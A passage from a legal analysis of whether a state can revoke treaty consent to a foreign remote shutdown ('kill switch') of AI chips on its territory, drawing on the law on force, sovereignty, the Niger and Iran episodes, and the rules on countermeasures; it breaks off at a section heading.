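Those who favour a state's present will over its earlier treaty consent usually appeal to the peremptory character of the ban on force. The Belgian scholar Olivier Corten argues that only ad hoc consent, not a treaty concluded beforehand, can prevent actual fighting by foreign troops from being force against the host state. Giorgio Gaja, who had earlier defended the Commission's article on consent, argued similarly in a 2006 report that a state could validly consent to a specific intervention, but that general consent allowing another state to intervene on its own initiative was inconsistent with the peremptory norm.

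Buchan and Tsagourias give three replies. First, they deny that the whole ban on force is peremptory, noting that the International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but not the wider ban on force. Second, they see no difference between treaty consent and ad hoc consent, since both cover the same military action. Third, they point out that the UN Security Council can authorise force against a member state over its objection, even though the Council's power also comes from a treaty.

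The point about the Security Council is a problem for Corten and Gaja. The usual answer is that the Council's power is part of the rule because the Charter contains both the ban and the power. Buchan and Tsagourias find this unconvincing, but it does distinguish the Charter from a treaty between two states. Their point about the ban on aggression would help the holder of a remote shutdown switch more than an army, because keeping troops in place after an agreement ends falls within the 1974 definition of aggression, while a remote shutdown might be force without being aggression.

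Their claim that the two kinds of consent are the same is the weakest of the three. The military action may be identical, but in one case the host state wants it and in the other it is trying to stop it. When an army fights its way past the host state's soldiers, it is hard to call that anything other than force against the state, however carefully the treaty was drafted. This seems to be the best argument for effective revocation, and it is strongest when the foreign state has to overcome physical resistance, which a licensor does not offer by merely declining to sign the next licence.

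### What a peremptory norm would do to the treaty

A host state should be careful about arguing that its consent was contrary to a peremptory norm. If the treaty conflicted with such a norm from the start, the whole treaty is void, because Article 44(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow the offending clause to be severed. The clauses that supply the host state with chips and limit its rivals' training runs would therefore be void along with the clause on shutdowns. The host state would have broken no valid promise, but it would lose everything it got in return.

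The state could instead rely on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations in any other treaty. The promise to tolerate force would then give way, and the rest of the agreement could continue. Hafner thought it beyond dispute that clauses allowing intervention fail to the extent that they condone a clear violation of Article 2(4). The switch holder would answer that Article 2(4) does not cover a shutdown the state has consented to, in which case there is no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

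Wippman's implied right of revocation avoids the problem in a different way. If the parties' consent to force lasts only until the host state objects, the treaty never authorises force against that state's will and so doesn't conflict with the ban. A court that wanted to protect the host state without voiding the treaty could find this reading attractive. It would find the right much harder to imply if the parties had expressly ruled revocation out.

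A committee of the International Law Association, another private body of lawyers, has been working on these questions since 2018. Its members include de Wet, whose views on African practice appear below, as well as Hafner and Lieblich. The committee's interim report, *Use of Force* (2022), has a wider scope than the Rhodes resolution because it covers civil wars and troops who stay after the host state withdraws its consent, even if there is no fighting. But treaty-based consent, the withdrawal of consent and the dispute over defences appear only as headings in a draft outline, without conclusions.

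The committee planned to submit its final report in 2026. The International Law Association's *The Conference* lists two sessions for it in Vienna that August, under the new title "Military Action with Consent". The full conference report is due in 2027, according to the association's *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026*. An adviser should check the committee's conclusions before relying on the Rhodes resolution, since they could strengthen it or make it look like a minority view.

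### Cyprus and Iran

State practice offers little guidance, because states have rarely used force under a treaty against the clear objection of an undisputed government. The best-known example is Cyprus. When the island became independent from Britain in 1960, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed its constitutional order by treaty. If someone upset that order, the three were to consult each other. If they could not act together, Article IV allowed each to "take action", but only to restore the order the treaty had created.

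In July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later, citing Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee as its legal basis. The coup soon collapsed, but in August the Turkish army launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where Turkish troops remain. Cyprus has consistently denied that the treaty permits military intervention. In November 1974 the UN General Assembly called for the speedy withdrawal of all foreign armed forces.

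The UN's reaction to the invasion, which Hafner treated as evidence against treaty rights of intervention, is weaker evidence than it seems. Article IV refers to "action" and does not mention force, so a state could condemn the invasion because the treaty had never authorised it. A state could also condemn it because Turkey went far beyond restoring the constitution. Neither reason implies that Cyprus could revoke consent it had validly given. Turkey voted for the General Assembly's resolution, and is unlikely to have done so if it had understood the text as a ruling against its treaty right.

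The Iranian example is closer to a true revocation. In a 1921 treaty, Persia agreed that Soviet Russia could send in troops if Persia could not stop a third power from using its territory as a base for attacking Russia. Later that year, the Soviet government explained that it meant only supporters of the fallen tsarist regime. It nevertheless relied on the treaty when it and Britain invaded Iran in 1941 to keep out German influence and open a supply route.

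Iran's revolutionary government declared the intervention clause and a related article void in November 1979. It did not claim to end the rest of the treaty, although the ordinary rules seldom allow partial withdrawal. The Soviet Union did not accept that the clauses had ended, but it never used them again, even though it invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in December 1979.

This is consistent with the view that a state can effectively revoke its consent to force. But Moscow had good military reasons not to invade a second country, and no court considered Iran's declaration. Iran could also argue that the clause had expired when the tsarist threat ended, or that the UN Charter had overridden it in 1945. A host state could cite the episode as an example of a government cancelling only the clause on force and keeping the rest of the treaty, but it could not claim that other states had endorsed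 the cancellation as lawful.

### African intervention clauses and the Niger crisis

African treaties contain the clearest modern examples of consent given in advance. The Constitutive Act of the African Union lets the organisation intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. A 1999 protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) covers a wider range of crises, including the overthrow of an elected government. A council of member states can authorise intervention by a two-thirds majority, and the protocol does not require the consent of the state concerned. A kill switch treaty that let a group of governments vote on shutdowns would be rather similar.

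On 26 July 2023 the head of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, overthrew the country's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the new rulers a week to reinstate him or face military action. Burkina Faso and Mali, which also had military governments, warned they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war against them. ECOWAS announced a standby force on 10 August. Niger's junta called the threats aggression.

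Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the protocol was enough to make an intervention lawful, because Niger had agreed to it, it named coups as a trigger, and it left the decision to the organisation. Erika de Wet, in a 2020 book that they quote, argues instead that customary law requires ad hoc consent at the time of the intervention, and that African states and organisations have applied such clauses in African treaties in line with a state's right to withdraw its earlier consent. She concedes that practice since the end of the Cold War is limited.

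Her reading fits most of the cases, but few of them tested it. When soldiers overthrew President Ahmed Kabbah of Sierra Leone in 1997, Nigeria already had a bilateral agreement allowing it to help against internal threats, and Kabbah also asked for help the next day. When The Gambia's president refused to leave office after losing an election, Senegal intervened in January 2017 on behalf of ECOWAS and relied on an appeal from the winner, Adama Barrow. In both cases the intervening states had an invitation from someone they regarded as the lawful president, so they did not need to rely on a treaty alone.

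A 2015 dispute with Burundi came closer to testing whether a state can revoke such consent. The African Union's Peace and Security Council told Burundi's government to accept a peacekeeping force or face intervention. Burundi refused, and the African Union then decided that the situation did not justify sending troops. Buchan and Tsagourias argue against reading this as respect for the host state's objection, because many doubted whether the violence was grave enough to meet the treaty's conditions and very few states had criticised the demand on legal grounds.

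Other treaties often expressly require a request from the state concerned. As Nolte notes, France's defence agreements with its former African colonies provided for intervention at the African government's request. Most of those agreements have since ended or changed fundamentally. The European Union's solidarity clause requires member states to assist one another after a terrorist attack or disaster, but only if the affected state's political authorities ask. Hafner considered this a good illustration of the need for additional consent. A switch holder could conclude the opposite, because drafters would have no reason to write the requirement into a treaty if general law already imposed it.

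Niger might have provided a better test, but the dispute was also about who spoke for the country. Bazoum had called for international help while under arrest. If he was still the lawful head of state, ECOWAS had ad hoc consent and did not need to rely on the protocol. If Tchiani's junta had become the government, ECOWAS would have had to rely on the protocol over that government's clear objection. Nolte suggests that a freely elected government can arguably keep its authority to invite troops even after losing almost all control. The same doubt could arise if a military regime took power in a host state and announced that it was revoking consent to a kill switch, because the switch holder might reply that the deposed president still consented.

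ECOWAS never intervened, and it lifted most of its sanctions on Niger in February 2024. A month earlier, Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso had announced that they were leaving the organisation with immediate effect. ECOWAS insisted on the year's notice that its treaty requires, and recognised their departure on 29 January 2025. Until then it still regarded Niger as a member, so in Buchan and Tsagourias's view, Niger's consent to intervention remained in force.

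## Deciding whether the rule on armed force reaches a remote shutdown

The arguments for revoking consent at any time, including the Rhodes resolution and the peremptory ban, all concern armed force, so a host state can use them against a kill switch only if a remote shutdown counts as force. To find out, a lawyer asks which rule the foreign state would break by stopping the chips if the host state had never consented. If the shutdown would break the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the host state has a strong but not certain claim to revoke its consent at any time. If the shutdown would only infringe the host state's sovereignty, the stronger case is for applying the ordinary law of treaties.

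Whether the rule on armed force reaches a remote shutdown depends on what is shut down, because the same mechanism can pause a research cluster or cut off the computing a hospital relies on. A host state might therefore be free to revoke its consent to some uses of the switch but have to tolerate others. Slightly perversely, the more harm a government has allowed a foreign state to do, the more easily it can withdraw its permission, so a foreign state that wants lasting rights has reason to prefer a switch that can do less harm.

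### Measuring force by its effects

The UN Charter does not define force. On the usual view, Article 2(4) covers armed force but not economic or political pressure, which the drafters declined to include in 1945. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to distinguish armed attacks from lesser violence. The Tallinn Manual, a study of the law on cyber operations by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, applies the same phrase to uses of force in general. Under its test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that qualifies as one.

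The manual's second edition, from 2017, lists factors to weigh: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, how measurable the effects are, military character, state involvement, and whether the law generally allows acts of that kind. The Dutch government endorses this approach but notes that the factors are not binding criteria. In a workshop report, the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) said that the manuscript of a third edition was planned to be finished in 2026 and published in 2027, and stressed that the edition would be academic work, not law.

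Most governments that have published a position use some version of this test. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, an entry in an online database the Estonian centre helps maintain, collects many of these positions. They share a focus on physical harm. In 2012 the United States gave as examples operations that cause a nuclear meltdown, open a dam above a populated area or disable air traffic control so that planes crash. Israel's example is reprogramming a railway's controls so that trains collide.

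A kill switch normally stops chips from working without damaging anything, and governments disagree about whether loss of function alone can be a use of force. Ireland thinks it can, if the operation significantly impairs critical infrastructure. Norway counts severe disruption of a power grid or telecommunications network as force, and possibly severe disruption of the banking system. Austria accepts that there can be a use of force without any physical effects, according to *Digest of state practice* (Nessa, Kleczkowska and colleagues, 2024). France and the Netherlands do not rule it out. Italy called the idea controversial in 2021 but saw an argument for it, because societies now depend so heavily on computers that a state can interrupt essential services without damaging anything. Of these governments, the United States ties force most closely to physical damage.

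The positions in these papers increasingly favour the host state, but states have not yet applied them in practice. The Cyber Law Toolkit reported no known case, as of 2022, of a state calling a non-destructive operation against its own critical infrastructure a use of force. Brazil observed in 2021 that, as generally understood, no state had ever called any cyberattack a use of force. Governments seem more willing to widen the definition on paper than to apply it to a real incident, perhaps because doing so would put them under pressure to respond.

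Negotiations at the United Nations did not settle when a cyber operation becomes force either. A working group open to all members discussed cyber security from 2021 to July 2025. Brazil, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wanted its final report to address the question, while Israel and Russia resisted, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*. An opinion article in The National (2026) reports that the negotiators removed a proposed sentence on the point after objections. It also puts the number of states with published views above 100, which must include the members of the African Union and the European Union, since both unions have issued joint positions.

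China has been less specific. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) declares that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure through cyber means, but it does not explain when sabotage counts as force.

### Whether a smaller shutdown breaks any rule

If a shutdown falls short of force, the host state will complain that it violates sovereignty. Few governments share the United Kingdom's view that a cyber operation cannot breach sovereignty as such. Brazil, Canada, China, Finland, Germany and many others treat sovereignty as a binding rule, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Sovereignty*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, most NATO members do too, though the United States gives the British view some support. Thailand joined the majority in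 2025, with South Korea taking a similar position, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*.

Scholars had the same argument earlier. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, pointed out that hostile cyber operations seldom reach the thresholds for force or unlawful intervention, so a rule of sovereignty is the only one the vast majority of them could break. They suspected that hesitant governments liked the freedom of having no such rule. Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, argued that sovereignty is a principle that guides relations between states but does not itself prohibit anything.

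Governments that accept sovereignty as a binding rule disagree about what violates it. For France, any unauthorised penetration of French systems may be enough. Canada requires significant harm. It considers that an operation that forces someone to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system probably does not violate sovereignty, but one that causes significant harm and makes the owner repair or replace hardware does. A kill switch that pauses chips and releases them undamaged could therefore violate sovereignty under France's test but not Canada's. If the switch works through licences, it might not meet even the French test, because a switch holder that declines to sign a licence has not penetrated any system.

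On the British view, revoking consent might leave the host state worse off. If the switch holder never needed consent for a modest shutdown, only the treaty limited its conduct, and ending the treaty would remove those limits.

The ban on intervention fills part of this gap. It forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other is entitled to decide freely, and the United Kingdom accepts that it applies to cyber operations. New Zealand's examples, as given on the Cyber Policy Portal, include deliberately disabling a state's healthcare, financial or electricity system. Stopping a training run against a government's wishes seems coercive enough. But a state that has promised by treaty not to carry out such a run is no longer entitled to decide the matter freely. The host state would have to free itself from both that promise and its consent to the switch before it could call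 the shutdown an intervention.

### Four shutdowns compared

A switch holder could idle every AI chip in a country for a week and then let them run again, without breaking anything or destroying data. Hardly any government would call this force. The Dutch government comes closest, because it does not rule out that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact could qualify, but a week's pause would have to do exceptional economic damage to qualify. Ordinary treaty law should therefore govern consent to such a shutdown.

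The host state's case is weaker still under a licence design. Refusing to sign a licence resembles an embargo, and the Dutch government notes that suspending trade has never counted as force, however much harm it does. The host state could reply that the test looks at effects and not at means, but effects cannot be the whole test. Governments have not usually called it force when a country stops selling gas to its neighbour in January, even though that may cause deaths. A better reply is that the host state already owns the chips, so the switch holder is disabling its property, not just declining to sell it more. That reply becomes more persuasive as the harm grows.

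Permanently destroying the chips is different, because burning out the circuits in a large data centre would destroy property worth billions of dollars, as a bomb might. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The National places it in the gravest category of cyber operation. Nessa and colleagues record that the African Union's 2024 position also covers operations that permanently disable critical infrastructure or civilian objects. Destroying a handful of chips would probably not count as force, although lawyers disagree about whether force has a minimum level.

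A chip that is physically intact but will never receive another licence is harder to classify. Its owner has to replace it, just as if it had burned out. Canada's approach to sovereignty treats the need to replace hardware as a sign of harm similar to physical damage, and a tribunal could reason about force in the same way. The host state may not need to argue that the shutdown was a use of force, though, because consent to pause chips would rarely extend to disabling them permanently.

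The strongest civilian case is a shutdown that stops hospitals or a power grid. Australia's test includes indirect consequences that the foreign state could reasonably expect, so a patient's later death can count even if the switch stopped only a computer. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03*, about an imaginary attack on a power grid, treats loss of life as a likely result when hospitals lose power. Most governments would call a shutdown that caused deaths a use of force. If backup generators worked and nobody was hurt, only the wider Irish or Norwegian approach would clearly cover the shutdown.

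This gives the host state an incentive to move hospital systems onto the covered chips after signing the treaty, so that it can argue that any shutdown would be a use of force. A tribunal might be unsympathetic to a government that had endangered its own patients, but a switch holder that knew about the patients and shut the chips down anyway would be hard to defend.

For military computing, the target of a shutdown can matter more than the damage. Poland and the African Union both give deactivating a missile defence system as an example of an operation that may be force. France says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defences could qualify even without physical damage. Turning off the chips behind an air defence network for an hour might therefore be force, even if idling civilian chips for a week is not. This reasoning would not cover chips that a defence ministry uses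 for tasks such as payroll.

A treaty that allowed destruction, lethal shutdowns or the disabling of a country's defences would be open to the argument that consent to force is always revocable. The agreements researchers have proposed are mostly about pausing large civilian training runs, and this argument would usually not apply to those.

Even when a shutdown counts as force, the position papers leave the effect of earlier consent unclear. Australia, the Netherlands, Norway and Romania list the territorial state's consent among the grounds for lawful force. Brazil, Ireland and the African Union list only self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. They may think that force used with consent falls outside the ban altogether, or they may not have considered consent. None of these passages deals with a government that agreed by treaty years ago but now objects.

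### The argument from territorial sovereignty

If the switch only pauses civilian chips, the host state needs a broader argument. It could claim that sovereignty lets a state revoke any consent to foreign control, whether or not force is involved. Hafner used sovereignty to defend revoking consent to military action, and the host state would extend his reasoning to foreign control of machines.

There is some support for extending the rule on armed force to a remote shutdown. In a 1981 declaration cited by Hafner, the UN General Assembly told states to refrain from "any economic, political or military activity" in another state's territory without that state's consent. If consent means the government's current consent, foreign control over a data centre must end when the government objects. But the declaration is not binding, and it does not explain how a state gives or withdraws consent.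 The Dutch government, discussing police searches of foreign computers, accepts that a state can give permission "by means of a treaty or other instrument". Sovereignty explains why the foreign state needs permission, but it does not follow that the permission must be continually renewed.

The Permanent Court of International Justice dealt with a similar argument in its first contentious case. In March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at the Kiel Canal with munitions for Poland, which had been at war with Soviet Russia. Germany had declared itself neutral and banned arms shipments to both sides, so the canal's director turned the ship away. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* went through the Danish straits instead and lost about two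 weeks, and Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany.

Germany argued that the right to remain neutral was an essential part of its sovereignty, and that the treaty could not have taken it away. The Court disagreed by nine votes to three. It accepted that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but denied that a state abandons its sovereignty by signing one, because the power to make binding commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. Germany had to pay damages for the delay.

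This is a serious obstacle for the host state. Germany was also resisting foreign use of infrastructure on its own soil, had security reasons for doing so, and had accepted the treaty after losing a war. If Germany could not rely on sovereignty to escape its treaty, a government that negotiated a kill switch treaty in peacetime and got chips in return should not be able to either. The Netherlands, Norway and Poland have since applied the same idea to cyberspace, describing the power to make treaties as part of a state's sovereignty there, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit.

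The judgment has limits. The judges said they would read limits on sovereignty narrowly where a treaty is unclear, though they found Article 380 clear enough. Two of the dissenters, Dionisio Anzilotti and Max Huber, argued that a doubtful clause should never restrict a state's freedom to protect its own security. A host state could use either approach to argue, for example, that a vague power to "suspend non-compliant systems" does not cover the chips in its ministries. The case also involved a smaller imposition, since letting a ship through a canal restricts a state less than letting a foreign state close the canal.

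The Court awarded damages for a refusal that had already ended. It did not have to decide whether the *Wimbledon* could have sailed through against Germany's orders. The judgment therefore shows that a host state can break the law by withdrawing consent it gave in a treaty, but it does not show that whoever controls the shutdown switch may act as if the host state still consented. The judgment also did not preserve the arrangement for long, because Germany repudiated the treaty's rules on its waterways in 1936.

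Sovereignty is a good argument when the host state has given only informal permission or the treaty is ambiguous, but it does not free a state from a clear promise. If it did, any government could cancel a transit right or an inspection agreement just by objecting. The International Court of Justice could also hardly have held that Hungary broke its obligations by withdrawing consent to the diversion of the Danube.

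### Foreign cyber teams working by invitation

No government has publicly given another a standing power to disable its computers. The nearest existing practice, which is much milder, is the "hunt forward" work of US Cyber Command, the part of the American military responsible for cyber operations. Since 2018, it has sent teams abroad to look for intruders on partners' networks, including in Ukraine shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and in Albania later that year after cyberattacks that the US and Albania blamed on Iran.

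Cyber Command describes the terms only in outline. The partner government invites the American team and chooses which networks it examines, and the partner's own specialists work alongside it. The team looks for malicious software and reports what it finds, but leaves the partner to remove it. The United States gets information that helps it protect its own networks. The missions are temporary. One in Estonia lasted about six weeks in 2020 and covered the defence forces' networks. Another in Lithuania lasted three months and covered defence and foreign ministry systems.

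The governments have not published the underlying agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a partner must give notice before ending a mission early. In practice, a partner could presumably close the team's accounts and ask it to leave. There has been no public dispute about this, so the missions are weak evidence of what the law requires and better evidence of what governments will accept. Even states that trust the United States enough to let its military personnel onto their defence networks have consented to one mission at a time, and have kept for themselves the power to change anything on those networks.

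The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime is closer to a kill switch treaty in form, because it contains standing consent. Under Article 32, investigators in one member state can obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, provided that someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. Although this consent covers only access to data, Article 47 lets a party leave the convention at any time, with effect a little over three months after it gives notice.

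## Revoking consent in practice and what the switch holder may do next

A host state can have the right to revoke its consent but exercise that right badly. Its notice might be unclear about what it is ending, go to someone without authority to receive it for the other side, or try to take effect too soon. Niger made mistakes of this sort when it told American forces to leave in 2024, although they left within six months.

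### Niger's broadcast and the American departure

On 16 March 2024 Colonel-Major Amadou Abdramane, the spokesman for Niger's military government, read a statement on national television. He said the government "revokes, with immediate effect" its agreement on the status of American military and civilian defence personnel, as The Intercept (2024) reported. Niger and the United States had made it by exchanging diplomatic notes in July 2012 and January 2013, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Defense* (2013).

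The United States did not move anyone at first. *US troops in Niger are staying put, for now* (Schogol, 2024) reported two days after the broadcast that about 1,000 American personnel were still in the country, including some 650 service members, and that the Pentagon was asking the junta what it meant. The junta had set no deadline. According to *US says it has not received a formal request by Niger junta* (Africanews, 2024), Celeste Wallander, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress on 21 March that Niger had not formally asked the troops to leave. She said the junta had declared the agreement void but had promised not to endanger the troops.

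The Pentagon had some reason to be unsure. A status of forces agreement typically covers things like which courts can try foreign soldiers, and it need not be the source of their permission to be there. A government could cancel it and still want the soldiers to stay. But Abdramane had also called the American presence itself illegal, which is hard to reconcile with continuing consent. In *Congo v. Uganda* the International Court of Justice required "no particular formalities" to end an informal permission, and it accepted an accusation at a summit as enough. By that standard the broadcast ended any permission that did not come from a treaty.

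Governments sometimes announce an eviction in order to bargain. Schogol recalls that Kyrgyzstan told American forces to leave in 2009, but that the United States kept its base there until 2014 by paying more rent. Uzbekistan was clearer in 2005, when it sent the American embassy a note giving the troops 180 days to leave. They were gone in under four months.

American and Nigerien officials met in Niamey, Niger's capital, from 15 to 19 May 2024 and agreed that American troops would leave by 15 September. According to JURIST's *US agrees to withdraw troops from Niger* (2024), Niger would clear the troops' flights, and both delegations guaranteed their safety until they left. The troops left their base in Niamey on 7 July and their $110 million drone base near Agadez on 5 August. U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* (2024) describes 15 September as a "mutually decided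 date".

The withdrawal therefore took 183 days, although the junta had revoked consent with "immediate effect". For the first 64 days, until the agreement of 19 May, the troops' legal position was weak. Forces that outstay an agreement can be committing aggression under Article 3(e) of the UN's 1974 definition. The troops' best argument was that anyone told to leave needs a reasonable time to do so, and that by promising not to endanger them, the junta had agreed to tolerate them while they prepared to go. The May agreement then gave them permission to stay until a fixed date.

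No court considered whether Niger had broken the 2013 agreement, so the episode is better evidence of how governments behave than of what the law requires. Niger could make the American position untenable because the troops needed its airspace and its protection. A switch holder that licenses chips from abroad needs neither, and it can withdraw in an afternoon by no longer signing licences. The host state would then need time to adjust, as the United States did when it took 183 days to leave Niger.

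### Preparing a notice that will stand up

The revoking state should first check who may speak for it. The United States formally called the military takeover in Niger a coup in October 2023. Yet the Pentagon asked the junta, not the captive president, what it wanted, and signed the terms of departure with the junta's representatives. This fits a 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica. William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States, held that Federico Tinoco's regime could bind Costa Rica because it had governed the country, even though it had seized power and Britain had never recognised it. A regime that can bind the state should also be able to revoke the state's consent.

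The case is harder when two rival governments each control part of the country. The International Law Commission recognised that a government's legitimacy can affect whether its consent is valid, but left the answer to other rules of international law. A switch holder that receives contradictory letters from the two governments would be wise to pause any shutdown that can wait, since it will bear the blame if it chooses the wrong one.

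If consent was given by treaty, the notice revoking it should be in writing and signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, if anyone else signs the final instrument, the other parties may ask for proof of authority. A spokesman's statement on television does not meet this standard. If the permission was informal, a letter from the ministry that gave it should be enough.

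The notice should identify every source of consent the state wants to end, because cancelling a treaty may leave an older letter of consent in force, and vice versa. It should also give an effective date, and a fallback in case the treaty does not allow withdrawal that early. A host state might write: "We withdraw from the Agreement and revoke any other consent to the disabling of equipment on our territory, with effect from 1 March 2031 or, if later, the earliest date the Agreement allows." If the host state relies on a ground such as material breach, it must name the ground and follow the Vienna Convention's procedure.

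The fallback matters because a notice that is too short may still take effect later, as Niger's did when it left ECOWAS, the West African bloc. The fallback would not have helped Hungary, which had no valid ground for ending the Danube treaty.

The host state should send its notice to the other government, normally through that government's embassy or foreign ministry. A treaty with many parties usually names a depositary, a state or organisation that keeps the text and receives notices. Under Article 78 of the Vienna Convention, a notice sent through the depositary counts as received by each party only when the depositary informs that party, so a host state that needs to act quickly should also write to every party directly. If an international body holds the switch, the notice should go to its executive head. The company that runs the licensing server also needs a copy, but notifying only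 the company would not revoke consent given to a state.

The two sides then have to agree on a wind-down. In its opinion on the World Health Organization's office in Egypt, the International Court of Justice said this should be done "with a minimum of prejudice" to either side, and that the duty to cooperate continued through the notice period. For chips, the two sides should also agree who will test whether the final unlocking licence works.

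### Iran's cameras and inspectors

Iran has restricted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, several times. In both 2022 and 2025, Iran had physical control of the equipment. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it had let the agency install more cameras than required by its 1974 safeguards agreement, a binding treaty. In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras it had accepted under the deal, but left about 40 covered by the safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to track Iran's key activities continuously.

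Iran had a respectable legal case in 2022. The deal described its measures as voluntary, and the United States had abandoned it in 2018. Iran had also separated the monitoring it regarded as optional from the monitoring its treaty required, as a careful host state should.

In 2025, by contrast, Iran suspended cooperation while its safeguards agreement was still in force. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's sites and scientists were secure, and the agency's remaining inspectors left two days later. The safeguards agreement lasts for as long as Iran belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not left. The agency maintained that the agreement did not allow suspension, and a state cannot change a treaty by passing a domestic law.

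Iran could not easily justify the suspension as a response to the bombing either, because a countermeasure may be aimed only at the party responsible for the wrong, and the agency did not carry out the bombing. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack with its reports, but it would have to show that those reports broke an obligation. It could more plausibly argue that inspectors should stay out of damaged sites until the sites were safe, but that would excuse only a delay at those sites, not a general suspension.

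Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025, and on 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. UN sanctions came back into force later that month. On 20 November the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By then the agency had been unable for five months to verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

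Iran's revocation of consent was probably legally effective in 2022 and probably not in 2025, but the agency lost monitoring access both times. A foreign state that relied on sending an "off" signal would have the same problem, because the host could disconnect the cable even if the foreign state had a sound legal claim. Licensed chips would give the foreign state the advantage. If Iran's centrifuges had needed a new signature from the agency every week, they would have stopped without it, even if parliament had passed the same law.

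### What the switch holder may do after revocation

If the host state revoked its consent lawfully, the switch holder must stop using the switch and has no claim. It can still respond with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as an embargo or an end to voluntary aid, which the International Law Commission calls retorsion. For example, it could refuse to sell the host state any more chips, unless it had promised to supply them.

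If the attempted revocation had no legal effect, the switch holder may use the switch as before, and the host state breaks the treaty by blocking that use. But a treaty that allows the switch holder to stop oversized training runs does not by itself allow it to stop chips because the host government tried to revoke consent. A switch holder that did so in retaliation could itself breach the treaty, despite starting from a strong legal position.

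Most of the difficulty arises when revocation takes effect but breaks the treaty. The switch holder can then demand that the host state end the breach and repair the damage, which could mean restoring its consent, paying compensation or both. Compensation might cover the discount the switch holder gave on the chips, or the cost of the data centres it closed in return.

A state can also pursue a claim for breach after the obligation itself has expired. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand. The next year France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years and not to let them leave without New Zealand's consent. It brought both home early, citing medical and family reasons. An arbitral tribunal accepted that illness justified removing the first agent but not failing to send him back, and it rejected France's reasons for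 removing the second. The three years had ended by the time it ruled in 1990, so it did not order France to return them. A host state that revokes consent twelve months too early could easily be in France's position, since few tribunals would decide the case within a year.

### The limits on countermeasures

A switch holder that cannot wait for a tribunal may consider countermeasures, which Articles 49 to 54 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility regulate. It may temporarily stop performing some of its own obligations towards the host state, but only to make that state end its breach or repair the damage, not to punish it. The switch holder must end the countermeasures as soon as the host state has complied.

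Under Article 52, the switch holder must first call on the host state to comply, notify it of the planned measures and offer to negotiate. The holder may skip the notification and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The Commission gives the example of a state that moves its money out of foreign banks before anyone can freeze it. A host state that could remove the switch from its chips within a week would present the same problem.

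If the switch holder takes countermeasures and a tribunal later finds that the revocation was lawful, the countermeasures were themselves a breach, even if the switch holder sincerely believed the revocation was unlawful. The switch holder must also still follow any agreed procedure for settling the dispute. Countermeasures must normally stop once the host state has restored its consent and the case is before a tribunal that can give binding orders. While the breach continues, a pending case alone does not require them to stop.

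Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", considering the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. In the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978, France had stopped Pan Am from changing to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The American measure was harsher, but the tribunal weighed the principle at stake for American aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses, so it did not find the measure clearly disproportionate.

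A switch holder could argue in the same way that control over dangerous training runs matters more than the rent lost while some chips are idle. The host state would cite the Danube case, in which the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was a disproportionate response to Hungary's breach because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the shared river's water. The host state's claim to the chips is in one respect stronger than Hungary's claim to the water, because the chips belong to the host state or its companies.

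Other states might want to take countermeasures too. If each party to the treaty limits its own AI because the others do, the International Law Commission's approach would treat every party as injured by the breach, so each could take countermeasures for itself. States that are not injured have a weaker position, because Article 54 leaves open whether they may do more than take "lawful measures". The Commission called the practice of countermeasures by such states embryonic. Western governments suspended Polish and Soviet landing rights after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, disregarding the notice periods in their aviation treaties. The 2001 articles do not cover action by international organisations, so an inspectorate holding the switch would have to look to its own charter and to separate articles that the Commission adopted in 2011.

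### Whether disabling the chips could be a countermeasure

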